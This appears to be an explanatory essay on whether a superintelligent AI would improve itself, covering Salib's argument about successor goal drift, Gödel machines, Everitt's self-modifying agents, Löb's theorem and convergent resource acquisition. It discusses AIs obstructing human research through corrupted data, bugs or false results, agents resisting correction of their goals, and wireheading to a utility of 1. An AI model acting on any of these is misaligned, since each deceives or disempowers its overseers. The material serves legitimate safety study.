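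Salib's main example applies this to paperclips. Suppose the original AI earned its rewards by bending metal into paperclips and came to value the bending itself. It trains a successor with the same objective function, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is much faster. Casting earns the successor large rewards, so it comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips than the original did, so it succeeds by the objective function. But the original wants metal to be bent, and the successor is using up the metal in moulds. The original would try to stop the successor, which might expect this and attack first. Salib concluded that the original would do better not to build the successor.

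The original can't easily solve the problem by copying its love of bending into the successor. It could find and read the code for an objective function, but its learned goals are spread across billions of numbers, which it would have to interpret before it could pass the goals on. Human researchers haven't managed to do this. Retraining itself instead of building a second machine wouldn't help, because the retrained AI may prefer casting, which is just as bad by the original's current goals.

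Salib gave three reasons for thinking that misgeneralization is the normal result of training. First, many goals correlate with any intended one, and training strengthens whichever the system happens to pick up early. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones. People plan breakfast, for example, without thinking about how many descendants they will have. Third, developers discard systems that openly cheat to raise their score.

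These are good reasons to expect an AI's goals to differ from its objective function, but weaker reasons to expect a successor's goals to differ from the original's, since two systems with similar training might misgeneralize in similar ways. Salib replies that an improved system is supposed to find new methods and may come to value them. Whether this matters to the original depends on what the original values. If it wanted paperclips and had bent metal only to make them, it would welcome a successor that made them by casting.

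### Copies, faster hardware and simple goals

An AI could avoid new training by making exact copies of itself. Salib worried that a large group of copies might do things that don't match its members' goals, as companies and governments often do. He also worried that the copies would compete. If the original's goal is to personally bend as much metal as possible, each copy will want to do the bending itself. He expected self-centred goals like this to be common, because training has to reward an AI for what it does. An AI that got a reward whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would hardly learn anything.

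This doesn't show that the AI would value only its own work. A robot that earns a reward for every room it cleans might come to want clean rooms, and then it wouldn't care which copy did the cleaning. The original AI could also reduce the risk from a large group of copies by designing them to delete themselves after each task and never copy themselves.

Salib conceded that faster hardware would be a "relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement". He pointed out that the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing. But an AI could buy chips or rent computers instead. Salib also thought that speed alone might change an AI's priorities. A simulated human brain running very fast, for example, would face different opportunities from the person it was based on, and would struggle to handle objects in a world that seemed to move slowly.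 Extreme speed might change a person, who wants many things and gets bored, but it is harder to see why it would make a paperclip maker want something else.

Even a cautious AI could run more copies of itself, buy better hardware, gather more accurate information or build narrow programs for particular jobs. One could defend Salib by restricting his claim to changes that might alter an AI's goals, such as retraining, and by adding that safer changes bring smaller gains. The restricted claim is more plausible, but it still allows a great deal of self-improvement. Safer changes could also bring large gains, since most projects would benefit greatly from a thousand extra copies of a good engineer.

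The difficulty of passing on a goal may also depend on the goal. If an AI's goal were a short formula, it might be able to write the formula into a successor and check that it was there. An AI with something like human values would have much more to get wrong. Salib's argument would then apply to the AIs we might want to improve, but not to paperclip makers. However, a short formula still has to refer to things in the world, and a successor that understood the world differently might disagree with the original about what counts as a paperclip. Current training methods also don't let anyone write a goal directly into an AI. Even a machine that could prove things about its own code would have trouble trusting a successor's proofs, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem.

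### How much risk is worth taking

An agent that maximises expected utility won't refuse an improvement just because it is risky. It will compare the risk with the gain. Suppose that the agent in the production example has a probability $p$ of losing its goal while it improves, and that it then makes nothing it now values. If it would make $Q$ units after a successful improvement and $H$ units without improving, it should improve when

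$$(1-p)\,Q > H, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 1 - \frac{H}{Q}$$

| Days available | Units if improvement succeeds | Units without improving | Largest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 61 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 135 | 100 | 26% |
| 200 | 975 | 200 | 79% |

With 60 days, the agent should refuse almost any risk of losing its goal, but with 200 days it should go ahead even if it will probably lose it. The same figures apply if the successor destroys the agent, because the worst the agent can do is make nothing. The acceptable risk would be higher if the successor still spent half its time on the original goal.

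The agent is this reckless because it values every unit equally and has nothing to lose at the start. It would be more careful if it already had a warehouse of paperclips that the successor might melt down. If it needed only 80 units in 100 days, it would have no reason to take any risk. People deciding whether to build a superintelligence resemble the agent with the warehouse, since they already have much that they value. Salib's comparison between AIs and people is therefore weakest for an AI with an open-ended goal that it has hardly begun to achieve.

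But the calculation also supports Salib's view that an AI might wait. Suppose the agent with 200 days faces a 50% risk, and that ten days of work on alignment would reduce it to 5%. If it improves itself immediately, it can expect about 487 units. If it does the alignment work first, it has 190 days left and can expect about 760. He mostly predicts this kind of delay, and its length depends on how hard alignment is.

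### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, whether an AI pauses self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that a successor might be dangerous, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He rated how dangerous each of the six possible orders would be for people.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
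| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

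Salib thought that an AI would most likely see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align a successor last, because he expected easier abilities to come before harder ones. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs the same understanding and must also surpass the best existing machine learning research. Alignment is harder still, because only a few of the many ways to build a capable AI seem to produce one with the right goals. A search for those few will probably turn up many of the others along the way.

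He thought the evidence from people supported the same conclusion. Most people can understand the argument that AI is dangerous, only a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, a leading model when he wrote, could explain the risk, including the risk to AIs that build other AIs, but didn't seem very good at machine learning research.

An AI that is able to improve AI might not be able to see the risk. Salib argued that a system with no awareness of its goals wouldn't know what to get better at. But developers can supply a test score, and a system can raise it by trying thousands of changes and keeping the ones that work. Salib reasonably excluded such tools because he was answering an argument about agents that improve themselves to achieve their goals, but a company using one would still get a more capable AI. Even an AI that can explain the risk might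 not care about it. It might have learned the argument from books and have no lasting goal of its own that a successor could threaten.

Salib also considered the possibility that he was wrong and that aligning a successor is easier than improving AI. He thought this would be good news, because people can already improve AI and so should be close to solving alignment. This assumes that people and AIs face the same problem. People have to get complicated human values into a machine, whereas an AI only has to preserve whatever goals it has, and it may be able to run experiments on copies of itself. An AI could therefore solve its problem before we solve ours. It would then improve itself without fear of losing its goals, and its successors would have those goals instead of ours.

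### Research without power

The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already argued that a paperclip AI might refuse to create a more powerful AI, though it would still do research. He used a model called a jungle economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one owns. People have strengths from 0 to 1. A new paperclip AI has a strength of 0 and has to spend resources to become stronger. If people of strength $s$ own $f(s)$ and reaching strength $y$ costs $c(y)$, the AI chooses $y$ to maximise what it has left:

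$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

A small increase in strength lets the AI rob slightly stronger people. If what it takes from them is always worth more than the resources the increase requires, it will keep strengthening itself until it is stronger than everyone and has taken everything.

Gans then assumed instead that an AI can improve only by building specialist AIs with their own goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist whose goal is power. The paperclip AI won't switch on such a specialist, because the specialist would be stronger than its maker and would spend everything on becoming stronger still, leaving nothing for paperclips. But the paperclip AI will switch on a research specialist, such as one that works on turning wood products into metal suitable for paperclips. The researcher can't seize anything, and the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The researcher won't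 switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason as its maker. Gans concluded that such AIs would have to get their resources through voluntary trade.

In this model, a machine declines one kind of self-improvement but keeps inventing. The result depends on a sharp division between research and power, which is hard to find in practice. For example, a process that turns wood into metal would work on someone's house as well as on a fallen tree.

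Gans considered two objections to his own argument. The first was that the paperclip AI might give the power specialist the goal of handing over any power it gathered. He replied that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it might keep running and gathering more. The second was that an AI might be able to improve itself directly and keep its goals. Gans had no similar reply to this, and accepted that such an AI would take everything, as in the earlier result. Salib thought Gans had assumed too much by allowing improvement only through narrow specialists and by ruling out a solution to alignment.

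### Buying improvements instead of making them

An AI might also decline to work on itself because other work would be more profitable. J. Storrs Hall argued this at a 2008 conference on general AI and again in 2009, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. He estimated that about 30,000 people were working on improving AI, and assumed that their combined progress matched Moore's law, the exponential growth in computing power. A single AI with human ability would contribute one 30,000th of this, so by Hall's figures it would improve itself by about 0.002% a year if it did nothing else. He thought it would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year.

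Hall argued that although an AI may get better at making chips, Intel will too, so the AI would need ever more skill before designing its own hardware became worthwhile. In his view, even an AI that was an expert in hardware should sell its designs and buy its software from someone else.

Buying faster hardware in order to do better is a kind of self-improvement, so Hall's AI declines only to do the inventing alone. His argument also starts with one machine of human ability. Hall imagined the 30,000 researchers resigning and paying for 30,000 AI copies to replace them. On his assumptions, the copies would do the work of about 5 billion people after ten years. He called this an upper bound and didn't expect it to happen, but it shows how much his argument depends on there being only one AI.

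Trade also requires someone worth trading with. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* suggests that advanced AIs would eventually learn to make everything they had been buying from people, and would then trade only among themselves. Hall's reasoning would still apply, because these AIs could still specialise. But Bostrom's singleton, which has no serious rivals, might have nobody to buy from.

### Rivals, developers and the predicted plateau

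Even if every AI would prefer not to improve itself, competition might make it do so. Salib suggested that AI development might be a stag hunt, in which each player is content to hold back as long as the others do. This is easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does. AIs might also cooperate better than people because they could show one another their code, exact copies could predict each other's plans, and there might be only a few AIs at first.

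If an agent can't cooperate with a rival, a risky improvement becomes more attractive. Suppose the agent with 100 days thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will stop it from making anything, and that improving itself would remove this danger. It can now expect only 50 units if it doesn't improve, so the largest risk it should accept to improve rises from 26% to about 63%.

Developers can put an AI under the same pressure, since they usually stop running old models when better ones are available. Salib thought this would give AIs an extra reason to obstruct human research, perhaps by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it might prefer to train the replacement itself, hoping to pass on some of its goals. Salib noted that an AI might even welcome a successor that fully shared its highest priorities.

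He predicted that when AIs reach roughly the level of an average person, progress will plateau until someone solves alignment, "at least if the AIs have any say". By this level he meant an AI that could readily do every cognitive task as well as an average person. He admitted that people could push AI past this point, including by running millions of human-level AIs together.

No plateau is visible so far. Salib published his prediction in May 2024. Two and a half years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and by then the leading companies were using AI for a growing share of their own AI research. Salib expected the pause to come from an ability to see the risk, and he thought GPT-4 already showed signs of that ability. It would therefore be odd to defend his prediction on the grounds that AIs may still be worse than an average person at some ordinary tasks, such as planning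 a wedding, and so haven't yet reached the level he had in mind.

The better defence of the claim that an AI might decline to improve itself is that AIs haven't had much say in AI progress so far. People wanted more capable models, paid for them and told existing models to help. If factory workers build the machines that will replace them, we can't infer that they want the machines. Likewise, this progress doesn't directly refute a claim about what AIs would choose for themselves.

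Rapid progress in AI counts somewhat against Salib's further suggestion that AIs could hold back human research, because if today's systems are trying to, they haven't stopped it. They may be unable to, they may have no goals that a successor would threaten, or they may care more about doing the work they are given. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to let an AI choose whether to train a successor, without telling it which choice they wanted, and see whether it became less willing as the successor's goals moved further from its own.

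## Mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves

An AI that might lose its goal in an upgrade has good reason to get a guarantee before changing anything. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. His design and the models that followed it make their assumptions explicit, so we can see which assumption each conclusion depends on.

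### Rewriting only after a proof

A Gödel machine runs for $T$ steps, and its utility at step $t$ is the total reward it expects from then on:

$$u(s, Env) = E\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's internal state, including its code, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$. One part of the software deals with the world by any ordinary method the programmers like. The other part searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards, the costs of each action, whatever the programmers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. It proposes a rewrite and looks for a proof that

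$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for a different one. This holds because the right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the machine would do if it kept searching, including any rewrites it would find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's expected reward from 100 to 120, but further searching would soon find one that raises it to 150. The expected reward from continuing to search is then nearly 150, so the inequality is false and the machine waits. Even with this guarantee, the machine may never find a rewrite, and one it does find may not be the best possible.

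The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true for the rewrite to be a good idea in reality. A consistent set of axioms can wrongly imply that electricity will be free from tomorrow, and the machine might then prove that it should switch to a program that wastes a lot of electricity.

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only if it can prove that the change is better according to its utility function. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a hard problem and a lifetime of 100 years proves that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. In another, the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as quickly as possible, so the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. A Gödel machine can also replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the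 old one.

The machine can't make an improvement without first proving that it is one. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time and memory to search for proofs. Schmidhuber expected small rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. For example, the machine may be able to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes, without calculating the utility of either choice. Supplying the axioms is harder. Even a machine superb at finding proofs couldn't prove that a new way of running a factory would be profitable unless its programmers had given it a formal description of enough of the world.

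### Judging a future self

Schmidhuber's machine uses its current utility function to judge each rewrite. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyzed agents that judge rewrites in other ways. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. In a second version, it chooses its next policy, the rule that picks its actions, instead of its next utility function. The model imposes no penalty for changing either. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less.

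A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then, and a realistic agent judges them all by the one it has now. If $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, they maximise these two sums:

$$\text{hedonistic: } E\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \qquad \text{realistic: } E\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

These are discounted versions of the two formulas in the dispute about Marian's blue wall. An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if it could never change.

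Everitt and colleagues imagined an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. The interface has a bug that lets the agent type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would use this command. It would then count every position as perfect and have no reason to play well.

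The agents in the model already choose their actions perfectly, so they cannot become more skilled. To compare adopting an easier goal with gaining ability, suppose instead that the chess agent can improve. The numbers here are invented. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The agent currently earns 0.5 a step. If it upgrades itself, it will earn nothing for one step and 0.8 a step after that. If it changes its goal, it will play carelessly and earn only 0.1 a step by the original standard. Suppose also that the hedonistic agent can foresee how it will play.

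| How the agent judges the future | No change | Better at chess | Utility set to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic, by its future goal | 5 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Ignorant, as if it couldn't change | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Realistic, by its present goal | 5 | 7.2 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent would rather get better at chess than stay as it is, but it prefers switching to the easier goal over both. No upgrade can improve on that goal, which already gives the agent the highest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$. Everitt and colleagues proved this result for hedonistic agents in general. They worried that such an agent might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. In that case it could still use better defences, but it would have no use for better chess.

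The ignorant agent turns down the upgrade because it sees the drawback but not the benefit. It is indifferent to the change of goal, so it might make it by accident. Everitt and colleagues warned that it might also damage its own circuitry, since it doesn't see how changing itself will affect its later actions.

Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. If its first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by this standard, then for every later policy $\pi_t$ that it adopts and every history $h$ that it actually reaches,

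$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

where $Q_1$ is the expected value of an action by the original utility function. In other words, the actions its new policies choose are always as good, by its original goal, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof is by contradiction. If a new policy would act worse in some situation that might arise, then adopting it would have lower expected value than keeping the old one, and an optimal agent wouldn't adopt it. The agent is free to make harmless changes, such as one that gets the same results with less computation.

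This is the best formal support for Omohundro's claim that agents preserve their goals, and it also shows what the claim needs. The agent has to foresee what each change to itself would do and judge the result by its present goal. Foreseeing this exactly may be impossible, because, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out, a complete model of an agent would be as big as the agent itself and couldn't fit inside its head. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety.)

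Keeping the goal can also be a problem for the agent's designers, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct a goal they specified wrongly. The agent may also remove any tendency to explore that they gave it, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

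The theorem covers goal preservation but not the main motive for self-improvement, which is to think better. It applies only to perfect reasoners, which have no use for a faster processor. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* notes that real agents can only approximate the ideal equations, and should be able to predict that more resources would increase their future utility.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the ability to self-modify is no longer harmless once an agent's rationality is limited. Mistakes could accumulate. For example, if an agent has a 1% chance at each step of wrongly accepting a rewrite that changes its goal, the chance that it still has its original goal after 100 steps is only 37%. The altered agent won't correct the mistake, because it judges the future by its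 new goal.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine may replace its proof searcher with a better one, and the new searcher will make decisions that the old one never examined. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an agent that acts only on proofs could approve such a successor. They were looking for what they called tiling agents, whose important properties would repeat from each version to the next like tiles on a floor.

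Suppose that an agent takes an action $b$ only if its proof system $T$ proves that $b$ achieves the goal $G$. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, or it wouldn't need the successor. All it knows is that the successor will do $b$ only if $T$ proves $b \to G$. To conclude that the goal will then be achieved, it has to prove, for every action the successor might take,

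$$\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$$

where $\Box$ means "$T$ proves that". Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that for any statement $\varphi$,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" unless the system can already prove the statement.

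The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". If $T$ proved $\psi$, it would also prove that it proves $\psi$, and from these two results it could prove $\varphi$. By the assumption of trust, $\varphi$ would then be true. This argument can be carried out inside $T$, so $T$ proves that if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$ is true. That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$ and therefore $\varphi$.

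Suppose the agent is considering melting down the only paperclip factory. If it could prove "if $T$ proves that melting the factory gives more paperclips, then it does", Löb's theorem would let it prove that melting the factory gives more paperclips. An agent that trusted $T$ like this about every plan could prove that every plan works, including the disastrous ones. An agent with a sound proof system therefore can't trust $T$ like this, so it can't approve the successor in the obvious way.

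A partial remedy is to give the successor a weaker proof system. An agent that uses $T$ plus the axiom that everything $T$ proves is true can trust a successor that uses only $T$. However, that successor must give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the problem is easier if the second agent may only think and not act, because the first agent then doesn't have to approve all of the second's judgements in advance. For a machine that edits itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

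Another approach is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something. Their knowledge must be true, but their beliefs only have to be consistent. The proof of Löb's theorem requires $T$ to be able to prove that it has a proof. This logic lacks the matching step from knowing something to knowing that one knows it.

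An agent can also fail by trusting its future versions too much. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed that some simple ways around Löb's theorem let an agent put off an important task forever, which they called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so it can safely leave the job until then. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

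Agents that reason with probabilities have a better way around this obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* similarly suggests that a system that makes provisional estimates and revises them in response to new arguments might be able to trust itself. A probabilistic agent could accept a successor it thought was 99% reliable. The obstacle is therefore serious for agents that demand proof, but it gives little reason to expect a superintelligence to decline to improve itself.

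Demski and colleagues proved two results about agents that maximise expected utility. The agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation one would face. In the simpler result, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy $\pi$ that involves self-modification, let $\text{eff}(\pi)$ be the policy that behaves identically from the outside without any self-modification. The authors assume that the world is "fair", in the sense that utility depends only on outward behavior:

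$$E(u \mid \pi) = E(u \mid \text{eff}(\pi))$$

The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can get the same result without doing so. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying. An agent that chooses all its future actions in a single calculation never has to trust its later self.

Demski and colleagues' second result is that an agent that chooses one action at a time can have a reason to change itself even if it reasons perfectly. Suppose you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will probably press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too. It would do better if it changed itself into an agent that chose both presses together. To rule this out, they had to assume that the agent never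 falls into such a trap. They called the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

### When an optimal agent takes resources and adopts technology

Perfect reasoners gain nothing from thinking better, but they can still gain from better tools. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled a universe made up of separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its actions can use up resources or produce them. Its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions in their final states:

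$$U(\bar s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

An agent can take some actions only if it has the right resources. A technology counts as a resource too, because it makes new actions possible, such as turning one material into another.

The authors call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it borrows and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make and later pay it back. Now suppose that the agent is indifferent to what happens in region $i$. Let $u$ be the best result it can get elsewhere without taking anything from that region. If a cheap lunch in region $i$ would provide the resources for a strategy worth more than $u$, then every optimal strategy takes resources from region $i$. If the agent does care about the region, but the difference between its best and worst states is only $\Delta u_i$, the same holds whenever

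$$U(\text{strategy with the resources}) > u + \Delta u_i$$

Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips without burning a forest, or 130 if it burns the forest for energy. If it doesn't care about the forest, it will burn it. If the forest's survival is worth 20 paperclips to it, it will still burn the forest, because 130 is more than 120. If the forest's survival is worth 40, it will leave the forest standing.

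In their own example, each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but doesn't care about one region. If the other regions together start with enough 0s, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the region it doesn't care about, or all but one. If it does care about the region, it sets bits there to 1 and burns nearly all the rest.

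These theorems give conditions under which an agent with a particular goal will take resources, whereas Gallow tried to count goals. The conditions exclude most of the reasons Sharadin and Gallow gave for declining resources. The agent can take any number of steps and cares only about the final state, so delay doesn't matter to it unless the model includes a clock. Extra resources can never harm it. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible by the end of time might meet these conditions, but someone who wants a stick of gum right now doesn't.

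The model gives an agent a reason to adopt useful technology, but it is less informative about invention, because its agent knows in advance what every action will do and never has to find out whether a new alloy will hold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their model handles intelligence enhancement only crudely, for example by supposing that an agent normally acts once every hundred turns and that certain resources let it act more often. They thought a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal further shared goals, such as acquiring computing power or becoming more rational.

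### How much rewriting can improve prediction

Even if a machine has a reason to think better, it may not gain much by changing its code. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, made this argument about prediction, which he regarded as an essential part of intelligence. He started from Bostrom's equation for the growth of intelligence:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. If the effort grows in proportion to intelligence while the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear.

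To find out how difficulty changes for prediction, Benthall looked at an agent that uses Bayes' theorem to work out how probable a hypothesis $H$ is, given data $D$:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

The agent can make this calculation more accurate until it is exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior, $P(H)$, because the prior is by definition whatever it believed before it saw any data. It can always gather better data, but that requires interacting with the world rather than rewriting itself. Benthall concluded that to predict better, an agent mainly needs better data and faster hardware.

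An agent that estimates how often a nearly fair coin lands heads from 100 tosses will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Without other evidence, better analysis of the same tosses can't reduce that error much, but 10,000 tosses would reduce it to half a point. The agent therefore has more reason to invent a machine that tosses the coin than a better statistical method.

Benthall himself said that his argument wasn't decisive. Readers in an online discussion, also titled *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replied that an upper limit on improvement doesn't matter much if it is far above human ability. One of them added that, for his argument to work, difficulty would have to grow at least in proportion to intelligence over the range that matters, and that Benthall hadn't shown this. That reader was right, because if difficulty grew only with the square root of intelligence, for example, growth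 in intelligence would be slower than exponential but would keep speeding up. The same reader objected that priors can be learned, and that much of intelligence consists of finding good approximations when memory and data are limited.

The argument is also much weaker for subjects where data isn't the bottleneck. A mathematician already has the axioms and a chess player already has the rules, so both could improve greatly through better algorithms alone. So could an AI looking for a faster way to multiply matrices.

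### Learners that may lose the ability to learn

Recent work has turned from perfect reasoners to agents that learn from examples. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) models an agent that can edit its learning algorithm, the family of hypotheses it can represent, the hardware it runs on, and the part of itself that decides which edits to make. The agent makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit will immediately raise its utility. The paper finds that such an edit may still destroy the conditions the agent needs to learn later. Learning here means that a limited number of examples is enough to make the agent's errors on new cases probably small.

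The conflict is easiest to see when an agent changes its family of hypotheses. Statisticians measure the capacity of such a family by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of cases that it can label in every possible way. The number of examples a learner needs to be reliable grows roughly in proportion to $d$. Suppose the agent keeps enlarging the family because a larger one fits its past experience better. Once $d$ reaches 100, there are sets of 100 examples that the agent can fit perfectly whatever the labels are, so a perfect fit to them is no evidence that it will predict the next case correctly. If the agent can enlarge the family without limit, no fixed number of examples is enough to make it reliable.

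*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to human oversight. If an agent has edited itself so that it no longer generalises from the limited number of examples people use to correct it, the corrections will have little effect on its behaviour in new situations. Unlike Everitt's realistic agent, this agent needn't be resisting anyone.

The result depends on the word "immediately" in the rule for accepting edits. Schmidhuber's machine compares total utility over the rest of its lifetime, so it would count the loss of future learning against an edit if it could prove the loss. An agent could also avoid the problem by capping its capacity, though it would then have to reject some edits that looked beneficial.

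Other models replace proof with testing. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) deals with a language model's harness, the surrounding software that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The agent receives material about its failures and generates a pool of possible modifications, of which only the valid ones are tested on tasks. The theory assumes that the mix of tasks from users stays the same however the agent changes. This is convenient but doubtful, because people tend to give harder jobs to a better assistant. The theory's guarantees also apply to measured reward, and extending them to what people really want requires a further condition.

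### How closely trained networks fit the models

A neural network in training isn't rewriting itself in the sense of these models. Everitt and colleagues noted that standard learning algorithms don't count as self-modification in their framework, because one fixed rule determines how the agent's behavior changes as it learns. Developers choose that rule for a neural network, and the network cannot accept or reject an update. The theorems become relevant when a trained network can start a training run, edit its instructions or change its harness.

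Even then, it has no utility function that anyone can look up, so we can't tell from its code whether it judges the future by its present goals, its later ones, or no consistent standard. No one can currently prove much about how a system with billions of learned parameters will behave in the open world, so an AI that strictly followed Schmidhuber's rule would hardly ever change its parameters.

Engineers who want self-improving systems have therefore relaxed the rule. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues tried to approximate the Gödel machine with coding agents that edit their own code, as the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine had done. Previous projects had favored the agents that scored highest on programming tests, but Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score is not the same as its potential for further self-improvement. Schmidhuber's inequality accounts for that potential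 because it includes the value of all later rewrites, whereas a test score measures only the present version.

Everitt and colleagues described perfect rationality as a possible limit that agents approach as they become more intelligent. If they are right, these models should describe a superintelligence better than they describe any existing network. But a superintelligence that could still gain from improving itself would not be perfectly rational, and Tětek and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that an almost rational agent will almost preserve its goals.

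## Would it be curious, or only calculate what knowledge is worth?

Unlike the agents in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a real inventor has to run experiments, and the people who run them are often curious. Human curiosity is partly the enjoyment of finding things out, and it leads us to investigate things that may turn out to matter. A machine could choose what to investigate without that feeling, by estimating how much each piece of knowledge would help it achieve its goals.

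### What a test is worth

Suppose a machine has to choose between two designs for a factory. Design A will certainly yield 100 units. Design B is untested, and the machine estimates that it has a 40% chance of yielding 180 units and a 60% chance of yielding 20. The expected yield of B is 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 20 = 84, so without more information the machine builds A.

Now suppose it can first run a test that shows for certain how B would turn out. If the result is good, the machine builds B and gets 180 units. If the result is bad, it builds A and gets 100. Before running the test, it therefore expects 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 = 132 units. The test is worth up to 32 units, and the machine should run it if it costs less than that. This is the value of information, which in symbols is

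$$VOI = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

where $e$ runs over the possible results of the test and $a$ over the actions available.

The test is worth something only because it might change what the machine builds. If B could yield at most 90 units, the machine would build A whatever the result, so it would have no reason to run the test.

A test can also be informative but worthless. A test that was right 80% of the time would be worth 16 units, but one that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing. A good result from the less accurate test would raise the chance that B yields 180 from 40% to 50%. That would make B exactly as good as A, so the machine would have no reason to switch, though a curious engineer might still want to see the result.

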